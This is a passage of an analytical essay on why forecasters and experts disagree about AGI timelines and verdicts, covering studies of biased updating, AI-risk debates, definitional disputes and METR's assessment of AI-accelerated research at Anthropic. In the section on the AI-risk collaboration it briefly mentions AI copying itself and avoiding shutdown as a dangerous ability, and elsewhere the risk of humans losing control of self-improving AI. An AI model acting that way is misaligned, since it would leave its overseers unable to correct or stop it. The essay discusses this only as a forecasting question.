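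Not everyone converged. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Patel had introduced him in an earlier episode as someone with longer timelines. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. In August 2025 Greenblatt, who expected AGI much earlier, had given a 15% chance of AI research being fully automated by the same date. The milestones differ, but Erdil's is probably harder to reach. So in late 2026 Erdil, a leading observer with a late median, thought drastic change before 2029 was more likely than Greenblatt had fifteen months earlier, which is almost impossible to tell from Erdil's median alone.

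Someone can take the benchmarks into account and still have a late median. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks than those who expected it later. But it points out that a person can also have a long timeline because they doubt that benchmarks reveal much about real work, and calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Erdil co-founded.

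### Who moved too little and who moved too much

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to revise. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. He also thinks some forecasters went too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. A forecaster can make both mistakes by ignoring a series of hints and then overreacting to the report that confirms them. But waiting for METR was reasonable for anyone who distrusted the companies' accounts, since the companies had an interest in sounding close to a breakthrough.

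His complaint resembles a finding in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The finding comes from a controlled experiment and from betting and financial market data. A single launch is usually weak evidence about a date years away, while several years of steady improvement are much stronger evidence. On that reading, Krishnan overreacted to GPT-5, and Karpathy, in October 2025, had underreacted to the preceding three years. Neither published a probability, so this is a judgment about their reasoning rather than a measurement.

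Kokotajlo's record since 2022 looks like the opposite fault, because his date went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back. If, to use invented numbers, his probability for an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 went from 50% to 20% and then to 55%, the movement would be 0.09 + 0.1225, or about 0.21, with almost no fall in uncertainty. He would fail the test if he did this on many questions, but 0.21 is far below the movement of about 2 that would show a fault in a single path. He also gave reasons at each step that others could check. He reversed direction when the evidence did, which is hard to explain by simple loyalty to an early date.

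Lifland's forecasts before 2025 are the strongest example of revising too little, as he largely acknowledges himself. Greenblatt's revision was well reasoned but looks worse in light of later evidence. Patel probably gave too little weight in 2025 to an argument he had already heard. We can't tell whether Cowen or Erdil revised by the right amount, because Cowen gave a verdict with no earlier probability to compare it with, and we have only one median from Erdil.

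Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's official expectation, from March 2025, that AI matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt expected this forecast to be proven wrong by the middle of 2027. If he is right, Anthropic's forecast will deserve less trust, though how much less depends on the probability the company gave it. A forecaster who put 30% on the same date would lose much less credibility than one who put 90% on it.

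## What studies show about bias, interest and failure to converge

Dwarkesh Patel took more than a year to give much weight to the argument that AI would speed up its own development. When people are slow to accept an argument, or never accept it, their opponents tend to suspect bias or self-interest. Psychologists and political scientists have tested for such bias, mostly with questions about politics, and a few researchers have studied how people disagree about AI.

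### The death-penalty experiment

The classic evidence for bias comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm opinions on capital punishment, half supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the penalty, and the other compared states before and after they adopted it. The students saw each study's result first, then its method and some criticisms. They rated the studies and reported how far their own views had moved, using scales from −8 to 8.

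| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in support for the penalty after both studies | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each group thought the study that supported its view was the better one. Lord and his colleagues called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically. The students also reported that the same mixed evidence had moved their views further apart, and this finding made the experiment famous.

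### What later experiments found

The uneven ratings have replicated well. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reused the 1979 materials with online participants. Among the 118 who read one study on each side, supporters of the death penalty rated the study favouring it 3.2 points higher than the study against it, and opponents rated the study against it 2.8 points higher. Both groups again reported that their views had moved further apart.

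People are poor judges of how far their own views have moved. Someone who reads a study she thinks is dreadful may say that it strengthened her opinion when she means only that it didn't persuade her. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report their own change. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a paper on disputes about violent video games, researchers who measured attitudes before and after did not find polarization, and if anything the two sides moved slightly closer. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that polarization was "a real but infrequent outcome" and distinguished it from cases in which people with no opinion formed one.

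The original experiment also lacked a control group, since every student saw the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock randomly gave 686 people different pairs of studies: two that found that the death penalty deters crime, two that found the opposite, two inconclusive ones, or a mixture. Opponents of the death penalty who read two studies that found deterrence ended up believing in it more than opponents who read two that found the opposite, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference among supporters was about the same. If unwelcome evidence hardened people's views, the opponents who read that the death penalty deters crime should have ended up believing it less.

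Two further experiments covered gun control and the minimum wage. The first surveyed 2,122 people shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, and the second surveyed 1,169. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. These estimates are averages, so a minority of participants may still have moved away from the evidence. The *Errata* to the published article corrects some participant counts and estimates without changing the article's conclusions.

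In the death-penalty experiment, opponents moved a full point on whether the penalty deters crime but only about 0.2 points on whether they supported it. People can accept a fact without changing the judgment they are known for, much as ARC Prize did after GPT-6 Astra. The experiment can't show whether people who do this are being stubborn, because someone may oppose the death penalty, or withhold the label AGI, for reasons the new fact doesn't affect.

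### Why bias and honest updating look alike

Uneven ratings don't prove bias either. A person with good reasons to believe in deterrence should be somewhat suspicious of a study that finds none. Two honest observers with different priors can even change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same result.

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little (2021) models people who want to be accurate but also want certain things to be true. He shows that, after seeing any evidence, each such person holds exactly the same beliefs as someone with a different prior who wants only to be accurate.

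Suppose an investor in chip companies would put a 50% chance on AI being able to do most remote jobs by 2030 if she considered only the evidence. Because she wants it to be true, she multiplies the odds by four and says 80%. Then a new result comes out that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds triple to 12 to 1, or 92%. An unbiased observer who started at 80% would also reach 92%, and the two would keep agreeing after each later result. Comparing how Greg Brockman and Gary Marcus reacted to Astra therefore can't show which of them, if either, engaged in wishful thinking.

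### Designs that separate them

One solution is to give people evidence that has only one correct response. In Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), participants first guessed a quantity, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be reliable then told them either that the true number was higher or that it was lower. Based on their own guess, participants should have thought either message as likely to be true as false, so neither was a reason to trust the source more. They still tended to trust sources more when the message was one they wanted to believe.

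This would be easy to adapt to AI. A researcher could ask enthusiasts and sceptics for their median guess at the share of office tasks that an unreleased model completes, tell them that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess, and ask how reliable they think the source is. Different priors could not explain a difference between the groups' answers, because each person would think their own median equally likely to be too high or too low.

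Another solution is to vary the order of the evidence. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same belief whichever piece comes first, but a motivated reader may skim over a fact once she knows it hurts her side. Little and Nunnari (2025) ran two experiments based on this principle in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*

In the first study, 1,500 Americans judged six real ballot propositions. For each one, they learned which party's politicians supported it and read a reason for or against it, in random order. They rated reasons about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the reasons agreed with their initial opinion. This looks just like biased assimilation, but seeing the party endorsements before the reason made no detectable difference to their final views.

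In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may bias how people process information more than party loyalty does. They also suggest, more speculatively, that politicians and activists are most at risk.

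Most of the people quoted about Astra resemble the participants who knew their side from the start, since a company president or a well-known critic usually knows which side they will argue before opening a launch post. The experiment can't show how large the effect is on these public figures, because they have held their positions for years rather than the minutes that participants had.

High intelligence doesn't seem to make people more biased, contrary to the popular idea that clever people are better at rationalising. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with the beliefs that unbiased updating would have produced, and found that the two were closer in more analytic thinkers.

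Narrowing the question may also help. In the experiments described earlier, where AI systems analysed identical data under different labels, Yang also tried versions of the medical task that specified more exactly what to estimate. The labels then influenced the answers less, but still had some effect. If people behave similarly, they have far more room to favour their side when asked "Is Astra AGI?" than when asked "What share of these tasks did Astra finish?"

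### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The studies of disagreement about AI concern its risks or its rate of progress. None of them collected judgments of a particular model, so they can show why informed people's views on AI fail to converge, but not how often people disagree about whether to call a model AGI.

The most intensive study took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published it in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Of the eleven sceptical participants, nine were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts.

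For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
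| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

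Misunderstanding can't explain much of this disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most economically relevant domains, which many people would call AGI, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

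80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises how much common ground there was about the long run, with some sceptics seeing a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. Asking only about 2100 would not have revealed this agreement.

The participants hoped to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. People often argue about the near-term economic effects of AI and about progress in many of its capabilities, but neither seemed likely to narrow the disagreement much.

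Carlsmith's rule about revisions explains part of this. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12%, and who would raise it to 10% on learning that AI had dangerous abilities, can give that discovery at most a 1.2% chance. The Institute argues more generally that when two people disagree a lot, probably no single question can be expected to close much of the gap, since otherwise they would already disagree less.

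Failure to converge is also fairly normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. The Institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, and had found its concerned participants through its funder and the effective altruism community. Its 22 participants therefore probably converged less than typical experts would.

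### Forecasts that came due

The collaboration followed a larger tournament that the Institute ran from June to October 2022. In that tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By 2025 some of the shorter-term questions had answers. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

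This counts against treating a strong general forecasting record as proof of good judgment about AI. If a rival forecaster had given the same results a 40% chance, each independent result would have favoured the rival by about 4 to 1. The same evidence counts less against the superforecasters' views on catastrophe. In the later collaboration, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave very capable AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and still thought catastrophe unlikely, so they could accept faster progress without becoming much more worried. The Institute leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

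Verdicts on AGI are closer to the tournament questions that already have answers than to the questions about extinction. Someone who wrongly expected benchmark scores to rise slowly has good reason to revise their estimate of what current models can do, whatever they think about extinction.

### Short readings and 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a much weaker intervention. He emailed 1,090 people who worked in AI or had published on it, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages. Three passages warned about technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, and the fourth was an ordinary news article used as a control. The readers became slightly more worried, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

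Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, Field could have detected only a large effect, so the result is weak evidence that the readings had no effect. An excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor test of whether experts can change their minds.

The survey is more informative about what divided the respondents beforehand. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. About 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Safety researchers were much more likely than academics to think existing methods could, though Field's sample included at most about ten safety researchers.

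Field found that opinions clustered. People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that its risks were overstated and that people could always turn it off. They were less familiar with ideas from AI safety research, and Field suggests that this explains some of the scepticism. But the correlations are weak. For example, familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation, had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

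### What the two sides disagree about

For a debate that stretches over years, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the exact points at which opponents part ways. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, covering 493 episodes between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises of five kinds:

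- **causal**, about what leads to what
- **forecast**, about what will happen
- **factual**, about what is already true
- **evaluative**, about what is desirable
- **definitional**, about what a word means

They then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared and how often it was the source of disagreement.

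| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

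The guests often discussed present facts but disagreed about them relatively rarely. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

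Pessimistic arguments also averaged slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47. This fits the Forecasting Research Institute's observation that concerned participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the Institute's post suggests that this may come from the position rather than the people who hold it, because anyone predicting a break with historical precedent has more to explain.

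The analysis is limited because Fridman chose the guests, most pairs of speakers never answered each other, and people can give reasons in public that differ from the ones that convinced them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their review did not cover the later sorting of disagreements into kinds.

Definitions would probably account for a larger share of the disagreement about Astra than of the disagreement about extinction. The answer to "Is Astra AGI?" depends on how AGI is defined, while the answer to "Will AI cause human extinction?" hardly depends on how anyone defines intelligence. A third debate that Koçak and colleagues examined, about AI companions, is a better comparison. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute the evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who develops companion chatbots, that they reduce loneliness, but he questions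 whether comfort from an artificial partner counts as what people value in a relationship. A critic who accepts Astra's test scores but denies that they amount to general intelligence makes the same kind of objection.

Definitions and values played a larger part in the companionship debate than the number of times speakers mentioned them would suggest, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. Speakers left about 40% of definitional premises unstated, compared with 9% of factual ones. If people talk about AGI in the same way, they will argue openly over scores without stating the definition that decides the verdict.

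### Money and contracts

Self-interest is a rival explanation for all of this. A person who makes a convenient claim may or may not believe it, and an observer often can't tell.

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells more chips when its customers believe in AGI, and it had just reported $96 billion in quarterly revenue, more than double the figure a year earlier. Roytburg reports that Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial incentive to declare AGI, while the head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee". Both have a point, since Huang's job gives him an unusually good view of AI development and a reason to exaggerate its progress.

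Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after the declaration, and had fallen 0.3% after Huang's similar claim in March. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that traders tend to sell Nvidia to raise money for shares that respond more to AI news, such as the data-centre company CoreWeave, which rose 15%. The fall therefore doesn't show that Huang was wrong, or that he had no self-interest in the claim, since his interest lies more in years of chip orders than in one day's share price. The week before the declaration, an Nvidia director had filed to sell up to $1 billion of his own shares. The sale might reflect private doubt, but rich people also sell shares for many ordinary reasons.

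An invented example shows how much a speaker's interest should matter. Suppose a chip seller would announce AGI with a probability of 90% if it had arrived and 60% if it hadn't. His announcement would favour the claim that AGI has arrived by only 1.5 to 1. For an independent tester with probabilities of 60% and 10%, the ratio would be 6 to 1. The seller's interest makes his announcement less informative, but it is still weak evidence for the claim. If he were certain to announce AGI either way, the ratio would be 1 to 1, and listeners should ignore the announcement rather than conclude that AGI hasn't arrived.

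His silence would be more informative. He would have a 10% chance of staying silent if AGI had arrived and a 40% chance if it hadn't, so silence would be 4 to 1 evidence against the claim that it had. People learn most from speakers with a stake in the matter when those speakers say something that doesn't suit their interests.

Investors have a financial interest in being right, but share prices are hard to interpret. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to look at inflation-adjusted interest rates, which he expects to rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth. He sees no sign in them of explosive growth. He also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, that found long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points around major AI releases. He thinks the fall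 suggests that the market was disappointed. But bond traders are betting on the economy, and an AI could meet a modest definition of AGI without changing growth much.

Contracts can give companies a more direct interest in what counts as AGI. The best-known example is the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI by $100 billion in profits. If one company gains rights or money when AGI arrives and the other loses them, the first has a reason to want a low threshold and the second a high one, even if they agree completely about the model. While such a clause is in force, a formal declaration of AGI also has legal consequences, so it commits the company to much more than an executive's remark about his personal beliefs.

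### Reputations

Critics and enthusiasts can both have a stake in the verdict without owning any shares. Someone known for saying that language models will never lead to AGI would lose standing, and probably readers, by admitting that one had. An enthusiast who has predicted AGI for years would enjoy being proved right.

Another commenter on the Institute's post argues that reputation distorted one side of the debate about AI risk more than the other. The commenter reasons that the concerned participants are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster has little to lose by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to examine the concerned group's arguments more closely. But superforecasters also have track records to protect, and the argument doesn't explain why the concerned group shifted its estimates further than the sceptics did.

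Social ties may matter as much as individual pride. In the Institute's collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following respected colleagues can be rational, because they may know something others don't, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group will change its mind slowly.

People can reduce these pressures by arranging to lose something if they are wrong. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did this when they bet on ten specific tasks, with an outcome that others can check.

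People with an interest in a result can still produce good evidence for it or against it. ARC Prize makes tests of progress towards AGI and would have much less to do if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, so readers have some reason to examine its refusal to call Astra AGI. But ARC Prize also reported how efficiently Astra played, which contradicted its own prediction. That finding deserves more trust because ARC Prize had a reason to hope for the opposite.

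## What evidence would separate a real threshold from a choice of definition

One way to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold that matters or has only met somebody's definition of AGI is to see which disagreements would remain if nobody could use the word. Knowing who has a stake in the word doesn't show which of the two has happened.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), developed this idea into a test. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Onlookers who agree about every movement can still argue over whether the man went round the squirrel. Chalmers's test has three steps:

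1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a claim that the two sides can state without it, that they still disagree about, and that is part of their original argument. Roughly, settling this claim either way would also settle the original one.
3. If they find such a claim, they should argue about it instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

The test can fail for a concept so basic that no other words express it, such as "good" in a language with no other moral terms. This problem doesn't apply to AGI, because people often define it in other words.

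In March 2026, Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. Without the word "AGI", his claim is that an AI agent could build a billion-dollar app, even if the app didn't last. A sceptic who doubts this disagrees with him about a fact, which one company's accounts could settle, but a sceptic who accepts it can only dispute whether to call it AGI.

Forrester and ARC Prize gave opposite verdicts on GPT-6 Astra, but ARC Prize could accept nearly everything Forrester meant by a "competent" AGI, so their dispute is almost entirely about how to define the term "AGI".

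Greg Brockman and Gary Marcus probably disagree about both the word and the facts. Without the word "AGI", they could still argue about how reliably Astra handles open-ended work, and a trial in a real company would provide evidence. But if Astra finished 70% of the work, Brockman might call that AGI and Marcus might not. Forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, by contrast, disagree about how soon AI could begin rapidly improving itself, and they could have nearly the same argument without the word.

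The test also shows when people only appear to agree. Huang and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, for example, both think AGI is here but mean quite different things by it.

Chalmers points out that a dispute about a word can matter a great deal when a contract depends on that word. Under the old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's board could declare AGI on its own authority and so end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced that clause on 27 April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032, so the agreement no longer depends on what counts as AGI.

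Disagreements over definitions are harder to resolve in public debate. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions, so that AGI₁ might mean a system that outperforms people at most paid work and AGI₂ one that learns any skill as efficiently as a person. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a chapter on the method, describes it as helpful but questions its assumption that people control what their words mean. For example, a company that announces AGI₁ can't stop investors from taking it to mean a more capable system.

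### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

Water freezes at a temperature that people don't choose, unlike the temperature above which they call a day hot. A real threshold in AI would likewise be visible to someone who had never heard of AGI. It might be a lasting break in the trend of progress, many abilities arriving at about the same time, or a self-reinforcing effect, such as AI speeding up the research that produces better AI.

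Abilities have so far arrived separately. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Breaks in a trend seem more common than abilities arriving together, but steady progress can easily look like a break. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in about 0.5% of its attempts (0.9⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes in about 60%.

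| Success on each step | 50-step tasks finished | Task length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Someone who tested only 50-step tasks would see a useless model suddenly become useful, while someone who counted mistakes would see the error rate fall from 10% to 1%, perhaps gradually. The last column also shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the manageable task about ten times as long. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never fixes one. If the 90% model caught and fixed four out of five of its mistakes, it would finish about 36% of the 50-step tasks, even though its first attempts were no more accurate.

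AI researchers had a similar argument about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models below a certain size did little better than chance at tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, while larger ones suddenly did much better. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If one wrong digit makes a whole five-digit answer count as wrong, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. When the three researchers gave partial credit, the same models improved much more smoothly.

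The jumps still matter despite that reply. An employer who needs the whole payroll to be right gets nothing from a file that is 90% right, so she does see a sudden change. Employers with longer or shorter tasks will see it at other times, because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time usually completes a seven-step task correctly but almost never completes one with 500 steps. Steady progress would therefore produce thousands of small jumps across an economy, spread over years.

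### Choosing a scale

Even a sharp bend in a graph may depend on the choice of vertical scale. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares two popular measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. The index has risen almost linearly, while time horizons have grown exponentially. He thinks both show essentially the same progress on different scales. If ability were proportional to time horizon, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

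A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A pupil who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. The Epoch index converts scores into units of ability with an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis objects that this curve is an assumption, and that the index applies the same shape to every benchmark. People also design new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

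Comparing how long developers take to get from one fixed level of ability to another avoids this problem, because that time is the same on any scale that ranks the models correctly. If a laboratory that relied heavily on AI took six months and one that didn't took a year, changing the scale could not explain the difference. The comparison would be most convincing if the faster laboratory reached the higher level first, since a later one could have saved time by copying.

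### Whether AGI would be a milestone at all

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AGI will not mark a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had gone off, and it affected the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly that technology changes an economy only as people adopt it. Firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. They also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what people allow it to do. However skilled an AI became at medical research, society could still refuse to let it run large experiments on patients. Whether an AI meets a definition such as "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" therefore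 depends as much on the world as on the AI, and they conclude that people could apply such a definition only in retrospect.

They concede that AI might learn to improve itself without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could have sudden effects for which the world needs early warning. They add that AI could meet a definition of AGI long before or long after it could do this. Narayanan repeated the concession in a July 2026 lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, but maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

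Fast adoption would be evidence against their main argument, and AI companies' revenue is one measure of adoption. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This growth is very fast, but its apparent acceleration could come from the mix of companies. Suppose one firm has $90 million in revenue and triples it every year, and another has $10 million and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither firm's growth rate has changed. Todd recognises this problem and asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total.

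People who think automated research would be a real threshold rely on the same possibility that Kapoor and Narayanan concede. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls AI that can build itself a major development in the history of technology and warns that it might increase the risk of humans losing control. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

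Whether that happens depends on what slows research down. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that the outside world limits progress, because products such as travel-booking agents have to fail in real use before developers can correct them. This slows work on travel-booking agents more than work on mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. AI research probably falls between the two, since much of it is programming but experiments still need time and chips.

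### Faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence on this question is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 key employees, and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it was very unsure of this and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of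 the current acceleration to AI (roughly 80%, according to Infobae), but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The newer, unreleased internal models are the main reason to think that the pace of progress has increased. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. A company can get a one-time gain like that by training a larger model. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about Mythos, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the older trend.

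Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates. Users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions, because people find such effects hard to judge.

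Even a real twelvefold gain for individuals wouldn't make the company's research 12 times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else. If AI makes her coding ten times faster, a week's work takes 22 hours instead of 40, so she is 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time at all, her output would only double. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses a model of this kind to argue that producing much more code need not speed up research by the same factor, though some of his colleagues disagree.

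Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgment for the most important claim, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

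METR has some independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, a criticism that a reviewer under the company's influence would be unlikely to make. METR's own caveats are more worrying than its ties to AI companies. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

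AI research can double its pace without each advance speeding up the next. Suppose AI research now takes six months to make what used to be a year's progress. If it stays at that speed, ten such advances will take five years. If each one shortens the next by a quarter, all ten will take less than two years. If research becomes harder and each advance takes 10% longer than the last, they will take eight years. A single comparison of the pace before and after October 2025 is consistent with all three cases. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding, so a second audit in late 2027 would be much more informative than further argument about the first.

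### Longer tasks, paid work and lasting memory

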